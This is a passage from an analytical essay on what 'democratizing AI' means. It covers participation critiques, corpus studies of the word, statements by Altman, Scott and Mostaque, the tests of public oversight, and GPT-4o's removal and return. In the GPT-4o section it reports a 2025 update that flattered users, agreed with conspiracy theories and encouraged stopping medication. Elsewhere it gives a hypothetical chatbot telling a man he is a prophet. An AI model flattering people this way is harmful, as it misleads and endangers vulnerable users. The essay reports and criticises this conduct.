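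These remedies are affordable for a large company. Paying 100 people $300 a day for 12 days costs $360,000. Venues, staff and experts might multiply that several times, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of OpenAI's revenue. The objection still applies to a town that buys half a dozen AI systems a year, because it can't hold an assembly on each. The town would do better to reserve public participation for systems that can deprive people of their income or liberty.

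Himmelreich also calls broad participation "morally myopic", meaning that it has blind spots and creates moral problems of its own. For example, Americans who write rules for a chatbot will naturally think about how it should treat people like them, and may forget the workers in Kenya who label disturbing material to train it. Neither of the two replies from 2024 deals with this objection directly. Executives and officials have blind spots too, and theirs may be worse. But a lasting agency can receive complaints and correct itself, while a panel that meets for two weekends can't. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on one-off panels, but a weaker reason to exclude the public.

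Finally, he argues that democracy is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. Many of them are angry about biased hiring software or discriminatory policing, but a majority can vote for both. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a process that really represents oppressed groups is likely to reduce such injustice. They offer little evidence for this beyond its plausibility, and they agree that majority voting alone isn't enough. They borrow the term "empowered inclusion" from the philosophers Noorman and Swierstra, using it to mean that the values and interests of affected people must actually influence the decision.

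Their main answer is that people should have a say whether or not it improves the results. If that is right, the objection doesn't refute the case for democratization. But it still matters to someone who wants less biased hiring software this year, who should probably start with discrimination law and compulsory testing.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) defend democratizing AI more generally in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*. They identify eight "traps", sceptical arguments that look plausible but rest on misconceptions, and argue that each can be resisted. They accept that democratizing AI may have real drawbacks, but they oppose dismissing it too early.

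Annette Zimmermann answers two common doubts in *How to really democratize AI*. One is that democracies decide badly because they are slow and polarized and often ignore experts. She replies that control by corporate boards and a technical elite is worse, and that the weaknesses of democratic institutions are a reason to repair them. She asserts the comparison more than she argues for it. It would also be harder to accept for some decisions, such as how to secure a model against hackers, which few people would want to put to a vote.

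The other doubt is that a few firms already control AI, so democratic control is impossible. Zimmermann thinks this fatalism is self-fulfilling, because the firms keep their power if the public does nothing. She thinks journalists and activists should publicize decisions before they are final. In Germany, for example, several states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names such as HessenData and VeRA, so voters may not know there is a contract to object to.

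This brings her fairly close to Himmelreich. Better reporting on police contracts would strengthen parliaments and the administration, which is where he wants the improvement. The two camps still disagree about whether existing institutions would then be enough. They probably would be for most software, but it is much harder to say which existing institution is supposed to be in charge of a social media feed or a general-purpose chatbot, which a company can change overnight for a billion people in many countries.

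### Input that constrains nobody

Other critics complain instead that the public already takes part but institutions carry on as before. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described participation as a ladder. On the bottom rungs, officials manipulate or educate people. In the middle they consult them, which she called tokenism. Citizens share or hold power only at the top. Maas and Moreno Inglés think that participation in AI rarely reaches the top, because participants can hardly ever refuse a system altogether. They want participation to be backed by measures such as legal powers and outside audits, and they suggest exploring different forms of ownership for AI.

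Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, try to explain why the problem persists despite so much criticism. They cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory AI, which found that most projects only consulted people. They attribute this to a "legibility trap", which can occur without anyone acting in bad faith. An institution needs to show that it listened, so it records attendance, sorts comments into categories and files a report. A comment like "The form is confusing" can go into a table of suggested improvements, but "You should not have this system at all" fits no category and drops out, although it would have constrained the institution most.

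Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents about three uses of AI by American public bodies. One was the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse and neglect in the county around Pittsburgh. They argue that the county made the important choices when it bought the system, before it consulted anyone. Detroit held a formal and fully documented process over Project Green Light, a police camera network linked to facial recognition, but the process changed nothing. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against facial recognition in the city for years, described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena count this exhaustion as a harm in itself, in addition to the time people lose when they testify repeatedly without getting an answer.

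Oakland, California, did better. Activists there won an ordinance that gives the public a role before the city acquires surveillance technology, one of the strongest such laws in the United States. But it has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the organizers immediately recognized as a way for the authorities to get around it.

Three cases that the researchers chose for their differences can't show how common the trap is, and official documents may omit private influence. The theory is also rather hard to refute. Pandey and Saxena attribute failed participation to the trap, and when participation partly succeeds, as in Oakland, they conclude that the trap has moved elsewhere. But the mechanism is believable, and it doesn't depend on hostility to democratization. Pandey also co-wrote the paper on the eight traps.

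The mechanism fits Anthropic's experiment surprisingly well, although the study was about public agencies. Anthropic needed instructions it could use to train a model, such as "Choose the response that is least biased." A demand like "Stop building larger models until an elected government approves" wouldn't work, however many people agreed with it, because it is addressed to the company and not to the chatbot. The format therefore excluded that opinion without anyone at Anthropic having to censor it.

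In the UTOPIA project of the 1980s, an early example of participatory design in Scandinavia, newspaper workers and researchers designed printing technology together, backed by a trade union and a legal agreement that the union could defend. The employer couldn't dissolve the union if it disliked the workers' ideas, whereas a company can decline to hold its next forum. Legislatures and regulators come closest to the union's independence, which supports Himmelreich's preference for them. But their powers depend on the exceptions written into the law, as Oakland's ordinance shows, so someone has to read the clauses before the vote.

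## How companies and advocates move between the senses

Most people who say they are democratizing AI seem to mean that more people can get access to something. Few have a union agreement or a city ordinance in mind. Several scholars had made this observation before Arjun Subramonian and three colleagues tried to quantify it in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*.

### The word in research papers

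The team collected papers from before 24 November 2023 from three leading machine-learning conferences and the main archive of research on language processing. They extracted every sentence containing "democra", which matches "democracy", "democratic" and "democratize", and got 4,203 excerpts. They then removed sample tweets, names such as "Syrian Democratic Forces" and other irrelevant uses, using a list of terms and checking by hand. That left 916 excerpts from 506 papers.

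In 213 of the papers, the researchers wrote of democratizing something. Another 67 discussed things that support democracy, such as voting, and 58 discussed dangers to it, such as misinformation. The 213 papers mostly associated the word with access, ease of use and lower costs, whereas the others more often discussed decision-making and debate. One member of the team also recorded what the researchers in each of the 213 papers wanted to democratize, how and why. The excerpts gave no cause in 59% of these papers and no goal in 75%. One group of researchers wrote of "democratizing the cost of pretraining", the first and most expensive stage of training a model, which taken literally would mean dividing that cost among everyone.

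These numbers are only worth something if two people reading the same sentence would label it alike. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which two readers agreed, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two readers scored 0.973 when they sorted sentences by their explicit theme, so the figure of 213 is reliable. They scored only 0.349 when they chose among 110 finer concepts, such as "access" or "citizenship". Subramonian and colleagues argue that this is better than it looks, because two people choosing among 110 labels would seldom agree by chance. But kappa already subtracts chance agreement, so their argument corrects for it twice. The claim that researchers mostly mean access is believable, but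 it rests partly on these finer labels, so it would be unwise to put a precise percentage on it. The 59% and 75% have no agreement score, because only one person did the labelling.

Those two percentages also sound worse than they are. About three-quarters of the papers that mention democracy do so only once, and most mentions come in the abstract, introduction or conclusion. An engineer who writes that a cheaper training method will democratize language models may spend the rest of the paper explaining the method, but the excerpt would still show no cause. To check, the team read 30 of the papers in full and found none that discussed what it was democratizing or set out how to do it. If one paper in ten did so, a random sample of 30 would include none of them only about 4% of the time. The 30 weren't chosen at random, but careful use of the word still looks rare.

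The count stops a year after ChatGPT appeared, so it can't show whether researchers have become more careful since. It also misses anyone who wrote about public participation without a word containing "democra".

Rubeis, Dubbala and Metzler (2022), in *"Democratizing" artificial intelligence in medicine and healthcare*, began with 2,071 search results and kept 35 articles and policy documents, mostly ones that discussed democratization in detail rather than in passing. They then asked who "the people" were in each, which is a useful question to ask of any claim about democratization. The answers varied a lot.

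| What people propose | Who "the people" are |
|---|---|
| Using AI to make medicine itself more democratic | Patients, often as consumers |
| Helping more people in medicine build and use AI | Doctors and medical researchers |
| Making health data more open and more representative | Professionals who need the data, and patients whose records supply it |
| Putting medical AI under democratic governance | Everyone it affects |

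Rubeis and colleagues didn't count how many articles took each view, and they read only English sources. Still, the articles in their sample discuss far more than access. The two studies cover different fields and their papers were selected differently, so the comparison is loose, but people seem to mean access by default and to consider the other meanings when they discuss the word itself.

The cardiologist Eric Topol, a leading advocate of the view in the top row, uses the word in a way that fits none of the report's four senses very well. He wants patients to own their health data, partly because it is their body and they paid for the tests, and he expects this to end doctors' paternalism. Rubeis and colleagues call this view libertarian and object that it reduces democracy to freedom from medical authority and ignores how few companies can process the data. Their objection is a good one,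 but a patient who holds her own scans can take them to another doctor. This gives her more power over her own treatment than a cheaper product would, though no say in how other patients are treated.

### Kevin Scott and Emad Mostaque

Kevin Scott of Microsoft switched between senses of "democratization" within half an hour in a 2021 conversation with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. According to the transcript, Scale Events' *Democratizing & Accelerating the Future of AI With Kevin Scott* (2021), Wang brought up the word first, saying that AI could "democratize access to technology". Scott replied in terms of democratization of development. He said that models offered through an API, which lets other people's software send requests to them, were a step towards democratization, and he proposed to measure success by how many new businesses people created with them.

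Scott then said he wanted billions of people to "get to decide what the machines do". He was talking about entrepreneurs who give instructions to their own software in places like Gladys, Virginia, the town of a few hundred people where he grew up. Out of context, the phrase could pass for a demand for democratic governance, but these entrepreneurs would only decide what their own programs do, within the limits Microsoft sets for the API.

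Near the end, Wang asked what the AI community should achieve in the next ten years. Scott said he wanted "real democratization". He was now talking about profits, and in the same answer he made his remark about a few West Coast companies keeping most of the value.

Scott may have seen wider development as a way to spread profits, rather than confusing the two. If enough people in Gladys start businesses with AI, some of the money will end up in Gladys. But this prediction could fail, because every business has to pay for the API, and the seller may keep most of the value even if a record number of businesses open. That outcome would meet the measure Scott gave at 21 minutes but not the one he gave at 47. He said "real" democratization the second time, so he may have noticed the difference. He also admitted that APIs don't solve everything. Very few places had enough computing power to build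 the largest models, and he wanted much more public money for universities so that they could build them.

Emad Mostaque's case is harder to defend. As head of Stability AI, he warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues quote this in support of democratic governance, but note that Mostaque was justifying his decision to publish Stable Diffusion, not commenting on who should make such a decision or how.

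Publishing the model partly addresses the "centralised" complaint in his warning, because thousands of people can then run the model without the company, but it doesn't address the "unelected" one. Nobody elected Mostaque, and PYMNTS's *Stability AI CEO Resigns and Calls for 'Transparent' AI Governance* reports that, by his own account, he held the most controlling shares in the company when he stepped down. He said on leaving that nobody could beat "centralized AI" with more "centralized AI", which was consistent with his warning about centralization.

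Mostaque has a decent argument. Nobody elects newspaper publishers either, and hardly anyone wants to, because people who dislike one newspaper can start another. Similarly, if enough people control a technology, perhaps none of them has so much power that the public needs to vote on who holds it. This argument works well for word processors but less well for image generators, because a teenager whose classmates use one to make fake nude pictures of her can't protect herself by running her own copy. She might well prefer a company she could sue or a regulator she could complain to. Mostaque needed to argue that spreading control was better than making it accountable, but by calling his rivals "unelected", he made it sound as if publishing the model did both.

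### Altman from February to August 2026

Sam Altman has probably used the word in more ways than anyone else. On 15 February 2026, the day before India's AI summit opened, newspapers reported on an article he had written about the country. According to *Sam Altman Champions 'Democratic AI' in India, Announces Major Expansion* (2026), he promoted "democratic AI" with a focus on access, adoption and agency, and OpenAI had 100 million weekly users in India. He also wrote that India would help define AI's future "in a way only a democracy can".

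Access and adoption are both about use, and neither depends on democracy. AI use is very high in the United Arab Emirates, whose people don't elect their rulers. If Altman is describing something only a democracy can do, he must mean something other than adopting ChatGPT.

At the summit on 19 February, Altman called democratization the only fair and safe path forward (Rediff, *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth*, 2026) and warned against centralizing AI in a single company or country (*Sam Altman Hails India's Sovereign AI Leadership at Delhi Summit*, 2026). He treated control of AI systems as a key question, alongside how advanced they become (Voice&Data, *Sam Altman says AI governance will shape the balance of global power*, 2026). On AI, he said that India, as the world's largest democracy, is well placed "not just to build it, but to shape it" (ANI, *India's leadership in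 Sovereign AI great to watch*, 2026).

Building AI is development, and shaping it sounds like governance. But in that sentence India does the shaping, and a country can influence AI without its citizens having any say. An Indian ministry might privately negotiate very good terms with OpenAI. The speech therefore uses "democratization" to cover use, development and a sort of governance between nations. This ambiguity weakens the safety claim most. Spreading AI among many countries and companies might well prevent totalitarian control, which Rediff gives as one of Altman's reasons, but it wouldn't prevent one of the many new users from designing a toxin.

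Altman distinguished the senses more clearly in April. BroadChain's *OpenAI创始人Sam Altman:理解社会对AI恐惧,主张技术权力民主化*, a Chinese news report, summarizes a post of 11 April in which he asked for power over AI to spread through both the democratization of technology and institutional constraints. Two weeks later, in OpenAI's principles, he wrote that key decisions should go through democratic processes "in addition to giving everyone access to AI". That wording shows he knows that democratic governance and wider access are different things, which makes it better than most of what companies publish on the subject.

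He then develops only one of the two. The principles contain one sentence on democratic decisions and don't describe any process for making them.

| Principle | What Altman commits OpenAI to, or expects | Closest sense |
|---|---|---|
| Democratization | Access for everyone, and democratic processes for key decisions | Use and governance |
| Empowerment | Better products, and as much freedom for users as OpenAI reasonably can allow | Use |
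| Universal prosperity | Cheap, easy AI for everyone, more infrastructure, and perhaps new economic models from governments | Use and profits |
| Resilience | Work with governments and others on new risks | Partly governance |
| Adaptability | OpenAI updates its principles and explains the changes | None |

Altman comes closest to describing a mechanism under "Resilience", where he expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and international agencies to make sure serious problems are solved before it goes further. He doesn't promise those governments a veto, which would be a large transfer of power, and collaboration doesn't normally include one. Under "Adaptability", he imagines that OpenAI may one day have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, but he doesn't mention who would decide. On Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels, a company that changes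 its own principles and explains why is still at L0.

Although the blog post is too short for a full constitution, it includes an explanation of why OpenAI buys so much computing power while its revenue is relatively small.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman contrasts control by a handful of companies with power in the hands of the people, and leaves out a market of many competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone powerful AI, as Altman intends, and remain a central supplier, just as an electricity company can connect every house in the country and still be a monopoly. OpenAI could still describe the result as decentralized.

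In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI takes the same step from power to access, this time without the word "democratization". It writes that concentrated power makes societies fragile and widely shared power makes them freer, and concludes, "That is why access matters." Whether access spreads power depends on what people can access and on whose terms. To its credit, the company also lists "public oversight" among the other things that matter.

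In a podcast interview in August, Altman said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). The article explains that he wanted social choices, not a few companies, to steer AI. "Social choices" could mean elections, or it could mean millions of customers' choices about which products to use. Customers do influence companies this way, but only by choosing among the products on offer. People who aren't customers, such as a translator who lost her job to ChatGPT but never subscribed to it, don't have this influence.

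In February, Sam Altman used "democratic AI" to refer to Indians' access to AI, their adoption of it and their agency. In July he was again using the phrase to mean AI that the United States and its allies build, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*.

Both claims could be true, but evidence for one doesn't support the other. Widespread use of ChatGPT in India doesn't give Indians a vote in American elections, and American democracy doesn't extend to choosing OpenAI's board.

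### What OpenAI does in politics

The Decoder also doubts the governance half of Altman's principle, asking how democratic decisions are supposed to work while AI laboratories put millions into super PACs. These American political groups can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is a founding backer of Leading the Future, one of the largest AI industry super PACs. The group launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and wants a single set of national AI rules instead of separate state laws. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's bill on the safety of advanced AI models.

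Brockman's donations don't flatly contradict the principles. He gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and began before the principles were written. Spending on elections is also a way of taking part in a democratic process, and the group's opponents can raise money too. But Altman asks for decisions that follow "egalitarian principles" as well as democratic ones, and donations this large are clearly in tension with that. An American may give a congressional candidate $3,500 per election. A donor who gives millions to a super PAC has much more influence than someone who gives a candidate the maximum, and more still than a voter who gives nothing.

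On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on AI safety (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). This is the best evidence that the company means the governance half of its principle. A law would bind OpenAI whether it agreed or not, and Congress could tighten it later. The call is also a specific request to an elected body, which the April principles did not include.

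OpenAI's proposal places little burden on the company until it is adopted, though, and twenty days after making it, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which no court can enforce. National rules can also reduce public control if they override stricter state ones, because state legislators, such as New York's, are elected just as members of Congress are. Whether OpenAI's proposal would give the public more power therefore depends on how strict the national rules are and whether states may go further.

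The Decoder reads the principle's line about AI laboratories not making all the key decisions as a jab at Anthropic, whose limits on the use of its models had annoyed the Pentagon. On this reading, a company that turns down an elected government is being undemocratic. The argument has some merit, since nobody elected Anthropic's managers. But companies in a democracy are normally free to decline a contract, and a defence department is only one part of a government, so letting it make a decision is very different from letting the public decide.

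### Advocates and academics

Advocates stretch the word too. *Democratic AI is Possible* clearly uses it to mean governance, but also calls meaningfully democratic AI "crucial" for AI that is pluralistic, human-centred, participatory and in the public interest. It might be possible to achieve some of these goals without the others. A competent food-safety agency can serve the public interest without consulting the public about each test, and an AI regulator might do the same. By grouping these goals, the paper gets some of the benefit of stretching the word that it would deny to a company that calls a free app democratic.

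Seger and colleagues start with four kinds of democratization, all in common use, but conclude that the term "ultimately refers" to governance. They argue that anyone who speaks of democratizing AI tacitly assumes that a democratic process would choose to spread it.

That may be true of Altman's speech in India, but it isn't true of the word in general. Nobody who says the internet has democratized Thomas Pynchon's novels imagines that people would have voted for this. Seger and colleagues have good reasons for wanting to reserve the word for governance, but these are reasons to change how people use it, not evidence of what they already mean by it.

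### Borrowed prestige or an ordinary second meaning

The most charitable view is that "democratize" has two meanings. The engineers in Subramonian's count seem to have used the newer one without trying to mislead anyone. Their readers were other engineers, who would have understood that a democratized model is a cheap one.

The less charitable view is that speakers equivocate, using one meaning of "democratize" to support a conclusion about another. On this view, their argument is roughly that undemocratic control of AI is dangerous and giving everyone access democratizes AI, so giving everyone access removes the danger. Each premise sounds reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the first is about who makes the decisions and the second is about who can use the product.

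To tell which is going on, we can replace "democratize" with "make widely available" and see whether the argument still holds. "Making 3D printers widely available" keeps the original meaning. So does Scott's answer about APIs, which was already about availability. Altman's claim from New Delhi becomes "making AI widely available is the only fair and safe path forward", which needs much more support, especially the part about safety. Mostaque's complaint that his rivals are unelected is no longer connected to his remedy.

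The charitable view is right about most uses of the word, including nearly all the routine ones. The problems are mostly in statements that draw conclusions about power from claims about access, and these tend to be the speeches and manifestos that reach the most people.

Lin thinks that even innocent uses of the word can do harm. She coined "democracy washing" by analogy with "ethics washing", in which companies publish ethical guidelines to deflect concern about what they do. In democracy washing, as she describes it, people apply the same label to practices that affect power in very different ways, and the label makes them all sound admirable, so nobody looks closely at any of them. She defines the term by this effect, whether or not the speaker intends it. Pointing out that the word deceives nobody therefore answers only part of her objection. Listeners might understand that "democratized"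 means "cheap" and still ask fewer questions than they would about a product merely called cheap.

Claims about democratizing AI could obscure who benefits, as speech recognition shows. Lin describes large voice datasets with too few recordings of people of colour and people who don't speak English, which makes the resulting systems work worse for them. If a company released such a dataset to everyone, more developers could use it, and they would build more systems with the same fault. The company would have democratized development, but some people would be worse off. Mozilla's Common Voice project could also claim to democratize AI, but it asks volunteers around the world to record and check speech, and has covered more than a hundred languages.

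Lin makes a similar point about tools for ordinary users. She distinguishes formal access, when neither price nor permission prevents someone from using a tool, from substantive access, when the person is able to use it. A free chatbot gives formal access to a man who has never used a computer, but saying that it has democratized AI for him ignores the harder task of enabling him to use it.

Lin argues that the label tends to block scrutiny, but she doesn't measure whether it does. Researchers could test this by showing half of a sample an announcement that a company is "democratizing" an AI tool, showing the other half the same text with "making widely available" instead, and asking both groups whether the tool needs independent checks. If the answers were the same, democracy washing would be a much smaller worry than Lin thinks. Without such a test, her mechanism is plausible but unproven.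 The attention that journalists and academics have given to Altman's principles suggests that the label doesn't always prevent scrutiny.

Seger and colleagues also disagree with Lin about what to do. They would replace "democratizing" with "broad accessibility" when that's all a speaker means. Lin would let speakers keep "democratizing" for use, development and governance, as long as they make clear which one they mean, because each is a way AI can shift power between people. The passage from *Built for broad benefit* slightly supports Lin's view. OpenAI moved from shared power to access there without using the word "democratizing", so restricting the word wouldn't have prevented the shift.

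Naming the sense wouldn't prevent it either, but would make the gap easier to see. Under Lin's rule, Scott would have said "democratizing development" at 21 minutes and "democratizing profits" at 47, and Wang might have asked him how he expected the first to lead to the second.

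## Whether free access and open weights amount to public oversight

Free access and open weights make AI companies' models easier to scrutinize, but they don't necessarily put the companies under public oversight. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, which makes its faults hard to hide. Anyone with a good enough computer can download Muse Glimmer, and researchers who have a model's weights can study it without asking permission.

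But noticing a fault is only part of oversight. The public must also be able to make the developer act on it, and must keep that ability as the system changes.

### Four tests

Most research on "democratic" AI deals with what happens before release, such as letting the public help write a chatbot's rules. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that this is incomplete. A democratic government needs the continuing consent of the people it governs, so they must be able to withdraw that consent. Likewise, people who approved a chatbot's rules in January should be able to object in June, once they have seen how it behaves.

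Suppose a chatbot has spent two weeks telling a man that he is a prophet, and his wife, who has never used it, is worried about him. Whether the public oversees this chatbot depends on four things:

- Knowledge: can she, or someone acting for the public, find out what the chatbot is doing and why?
- Standing: does anyone have to hear her complaint, although she isn't a user?
- Power: can the public make the developer fix the chatbot or withdraw it?
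- Duration: will the public still have this power next year, after several updates?

Dai and colleagues propose a system called aggregated individual reporting, which would help with some of these tests. People report specific experiences with a particular AI system, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The United States already has a similar system for vaccines, in which people report bad reactions to a national database and officials investigate any reaction that turns up unusually often. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, individual doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, but researchers had to analyse many reports together to see that the extra risk seemed to fall on younger men.

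Collecting complaints achieves much less if no one combines them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to reply. A thousand customers could each get a reply about the same unfair fee while the bank keeps charging it. Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in these complaints led to enforcement or a new law.

Combining reports takes some care, though. Suppose recent immigrants make up a tenth of a bank's loan applicants but send in a quarter of the complaints about its lending algorithm. Their share of complaints is 2.5 times their share of applicants. The algorithm may treat them worse, or they may be readier to complain. One method assumes a limit on how much readiness to complain can vary between groups. If no group is more than twice as ready to complain as the average, readiness alone can't explain a ratio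 of 2.5. The method also has to allow for chance, because an administrator who looks for a pattern after every new complaint will eventually find one by luck.

Much depends on who runs the system. OpenAI could act immediately on reports about ChatGPT, but it could also ignore them or keep them quiet. A charity would have no reason to keep them quiet, but it could only press OpenAI through publicity and the courts, and it might run out of money.

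The proposal would do a lot for knowledge and could give the wife standing, since relatives and patients can report as well as users, but it would do much less for power. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a developer doesn't have to act on what people report, which weakens their comparison with consent. Voters can remove a government by withdrawing their consent, but even a thousand reports can't force OpenAI to act. Dai and colleagues also know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

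### What each kind of access provides

Companies offer access to AI in several forms, and none of them passes all four tests.

| Kind of access | Knowledge | Standing for non-users | Power over the developer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot | Some: anyone can try it | None | None, only pressure | None: the company can end access |
| Paid programming access | More: large tests on a fixed version | None | None, though big customers can press harder | None: the company can retire the version |
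| Open weights | A lot about what the model does, less about why | None | None, but full control of one's own copy | Control of one's own copy lasts |
| Full open source | A lot about both | None | None, but full control of one's own copy | The same, and people can rebuild the model |

The four kinds of access differ most in what they let outsiders learn. Anyone can ask a free chatbot for medical advice and judge the answer, but they usually can't see the hidden instructions the company gives it, and the company may change the chatbot overnight. With paid programming access, a researcher's software can send thousands of slightly different questions to a version that stays the same. She might find that the model gives worse financial advice to people with foreign names, but not what in its training caused this. With open weights, she can also examine the numbers inside the model and retrain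 it to see what changes. Full open source adds the training code and information about the data, so she may be able to trace the fault to its source. Even then, she doesn't know why the developer's managers thought the model was safe to release, or what they are building next.

None of these forms of access gives the people affected standing. The worried wife could open a free account and report a bad answer, but the company wouldn't owe her a reply. A contract for programming access is between the developer and the business that pays for it, so it gives no rights to a loan applicant whom the business turns down. Someone harmed by a stranger using open weights may be unable to find out which model was used. Open-source projects often let anybody report a fault in public, which is better, but the people who run them can close the report unread. The people affected may have rights under other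 laws, such as those against discrimination, but those rights don't come from access to the model.

Free users have little power over an AI system beyond complaining. A business that spends millions on API access has more influence, and may have a contract it can enforce, but it will naturally use these to protect itself. People with open weights or a full open-source system can change it without persuading anyone, which gives them more power than *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* allows for. The paper describes access as "leased to users" while the owner keeps control, which is true of ChatGPT but not of a model that people have on their own computers. Still, these people can't make the developer correct the original model or make others use the corrected version.

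The chatbot and paid access never gave the public any power, so the question of how long that power lasts doesn't arise. The owner of a downloaded copy can keep it for as long as she has a machine to run it. With full open source, people could also train a corrected model from scratch years after the developer lost interest, if they could pay for the computing. However, this durability also makes public control harder, because an elected government that wanted to withdraw the model would have to find every copy.

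### GPT-4o's removal and return

The history of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, shows how much users can achieve by protest alone.

Users had one clear success. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model start flattering people. Users posted examples of it agreeing with conspiracy theories and encouraging them to stop taking their medication, and about a week later OpenAI withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues think it helped that the fault affected nearly everyone and made for funny or shocking posts. Posts about a fault that harmed a few hundred people with a rare illness would probably not have spread as widely.

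On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. People who had built their work around GPT-4o lost it without warning, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*. Thousands of them posted petitions and complaints, and some questioned Sam Altman directly in an online discussion. He soon said that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could have the model back while OpenAI watched how much they used it. Within a week of the launch he had restored it for all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before removing it again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, but free users didn't get it back.

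Even subscribers didn't always get the model they picked. In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation. On 29 January 2026, the company gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Some business and education customers kept it inside their own customized chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Nobody outside the company could enforce Altman's promise of plenty of notice or rule on whether 15 days met it.

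OpenAI (2026) gave as its reasons that it had improved the personality of its newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. How much the 0.1% figure shows depends on who counts as a user. People on the free plan couldn't choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI counted them, and if about one user in twelve was paying, as in late 2026, then about 1.2% of the people who could choose the model did so on a given day. If the total was the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in October 2025, 0.1% is 800,000 people.

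OpenAI may still have been right to retire the model. Keeping old models running costs money, and the company had said that GPT-5 was less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. But users couldn't check the figure or appeal the decision.

Two studies of posts under the hashtag #keep4o suggest that people were bothered by this as well as by losing the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. The posts about losing a choice weren't clearly more likely to express grief or affection for the model, so they don't seem to have been just longer or more emotional. The sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who join a campaign are not typical users.

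*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and sorted them with GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. About 27,600 posts made a specific demand. The most common demand, in 46% of those posts, was for OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, followed by calls to keep or restore GPT-4o, at 42%. These percentages are rough because Wu hasn't yet checked the sorting of demands against human readers' judgments.

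Lai writes that users had "no meaningful say" in the removal. This slightly overstates the case for August, when OpenAI reversed its decision within days, but Wu's counts support the general point. Posts peaked around the final retirement in February, and that protest failed. If the campaign had had power of its own, it should have done better as it grew. Its success seems to have depended on whether OpenAI was willing to give way.

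The campaign's success in August was not necessarily good for the public, either. The prophet's wife might have been glad to see GPT-4o go, but only subscribers' views counted. A regulator would have had to weigh her interests against those of the people who relied on the model, and might reasonably have decided either way.

### Publishing weights is hard to undo

If OpenAI had published GPT-4o's weights, it could not have taken the model away from the people who loved it. In Wu's collection, 976 posts asked for ways to preserve the model or run it independently, and publishing the weights was one of their suggestions.

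Open weights would have suited them very well, but would also have weakened the correction of April 2025. OpenAI could replace the flattering version for everyone at once because nobody else had a copy. If thousands of people had held copies, anyone who enjoyed the flattery or wanted to use it to manipulate others could have kept that version.

Publishing a model affects even people who never download it, and usually one company decides whether to do it. Emad Mostaque's release of Stable Diffusion is the standard example. He defended it by attacking unelected control, which Seger finds ironic in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, because a single company had decided that everyone should have a system that could make beautiful art and also damaging fake pictures of real people. The people in the pictures had no part in the decision. Seger adds that democracies often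 choose to restrict access, as they do with speed limits, guns and medicines. The public might well have voted to release Stable Diffusion, but it never had the chance. Mostaque has since left the company, but his successors can't recall the copies.

A model's weights are an ordinary computer file, and the compressed version of Muse Glimmer would fit on a cheap memory stick. If Meta deleted the model from every website, people who already had a copy could keep using it. The European Commission can order a model off the European market, but it has no practical way to remove it from people's laptops.

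Very large models such as Muse Spark Open are a partial exception, because most people who use them rent access from hosting companies. A government could order those companies to stop, which would probably end most use of the models. Private copies would survive, but mainly at organizations that could afford the hardware. The most powerful open models may therefore be easier to control than small ones, at least until ordinary computers can run them.

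Meta's changes of policy in 2026 show how much access to a model depends on its publisher. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April, returned to open releases in August, and published a version of Muse Spark in October while holding back two newer models. Each choice may have been sensible, but Meta decided each time what to release.

These decisions weren't equally serious, though. Meta could reverse its April decision to withhold the model, and did so six months later, but it can't undo the August and October releases. A public that could influence only a few of Meta's decisions should therefore concentrate on releases, and act before they happen. Dai and colleagues' idea of withdrawing consent works well for a chatbot on a company's own computers, because the company can change it for everyone. For open weights, much of the oversight has to come before publication, through outside testing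 or a staged release, because later objections can affect only the next model.

### The sale of Hugging Face

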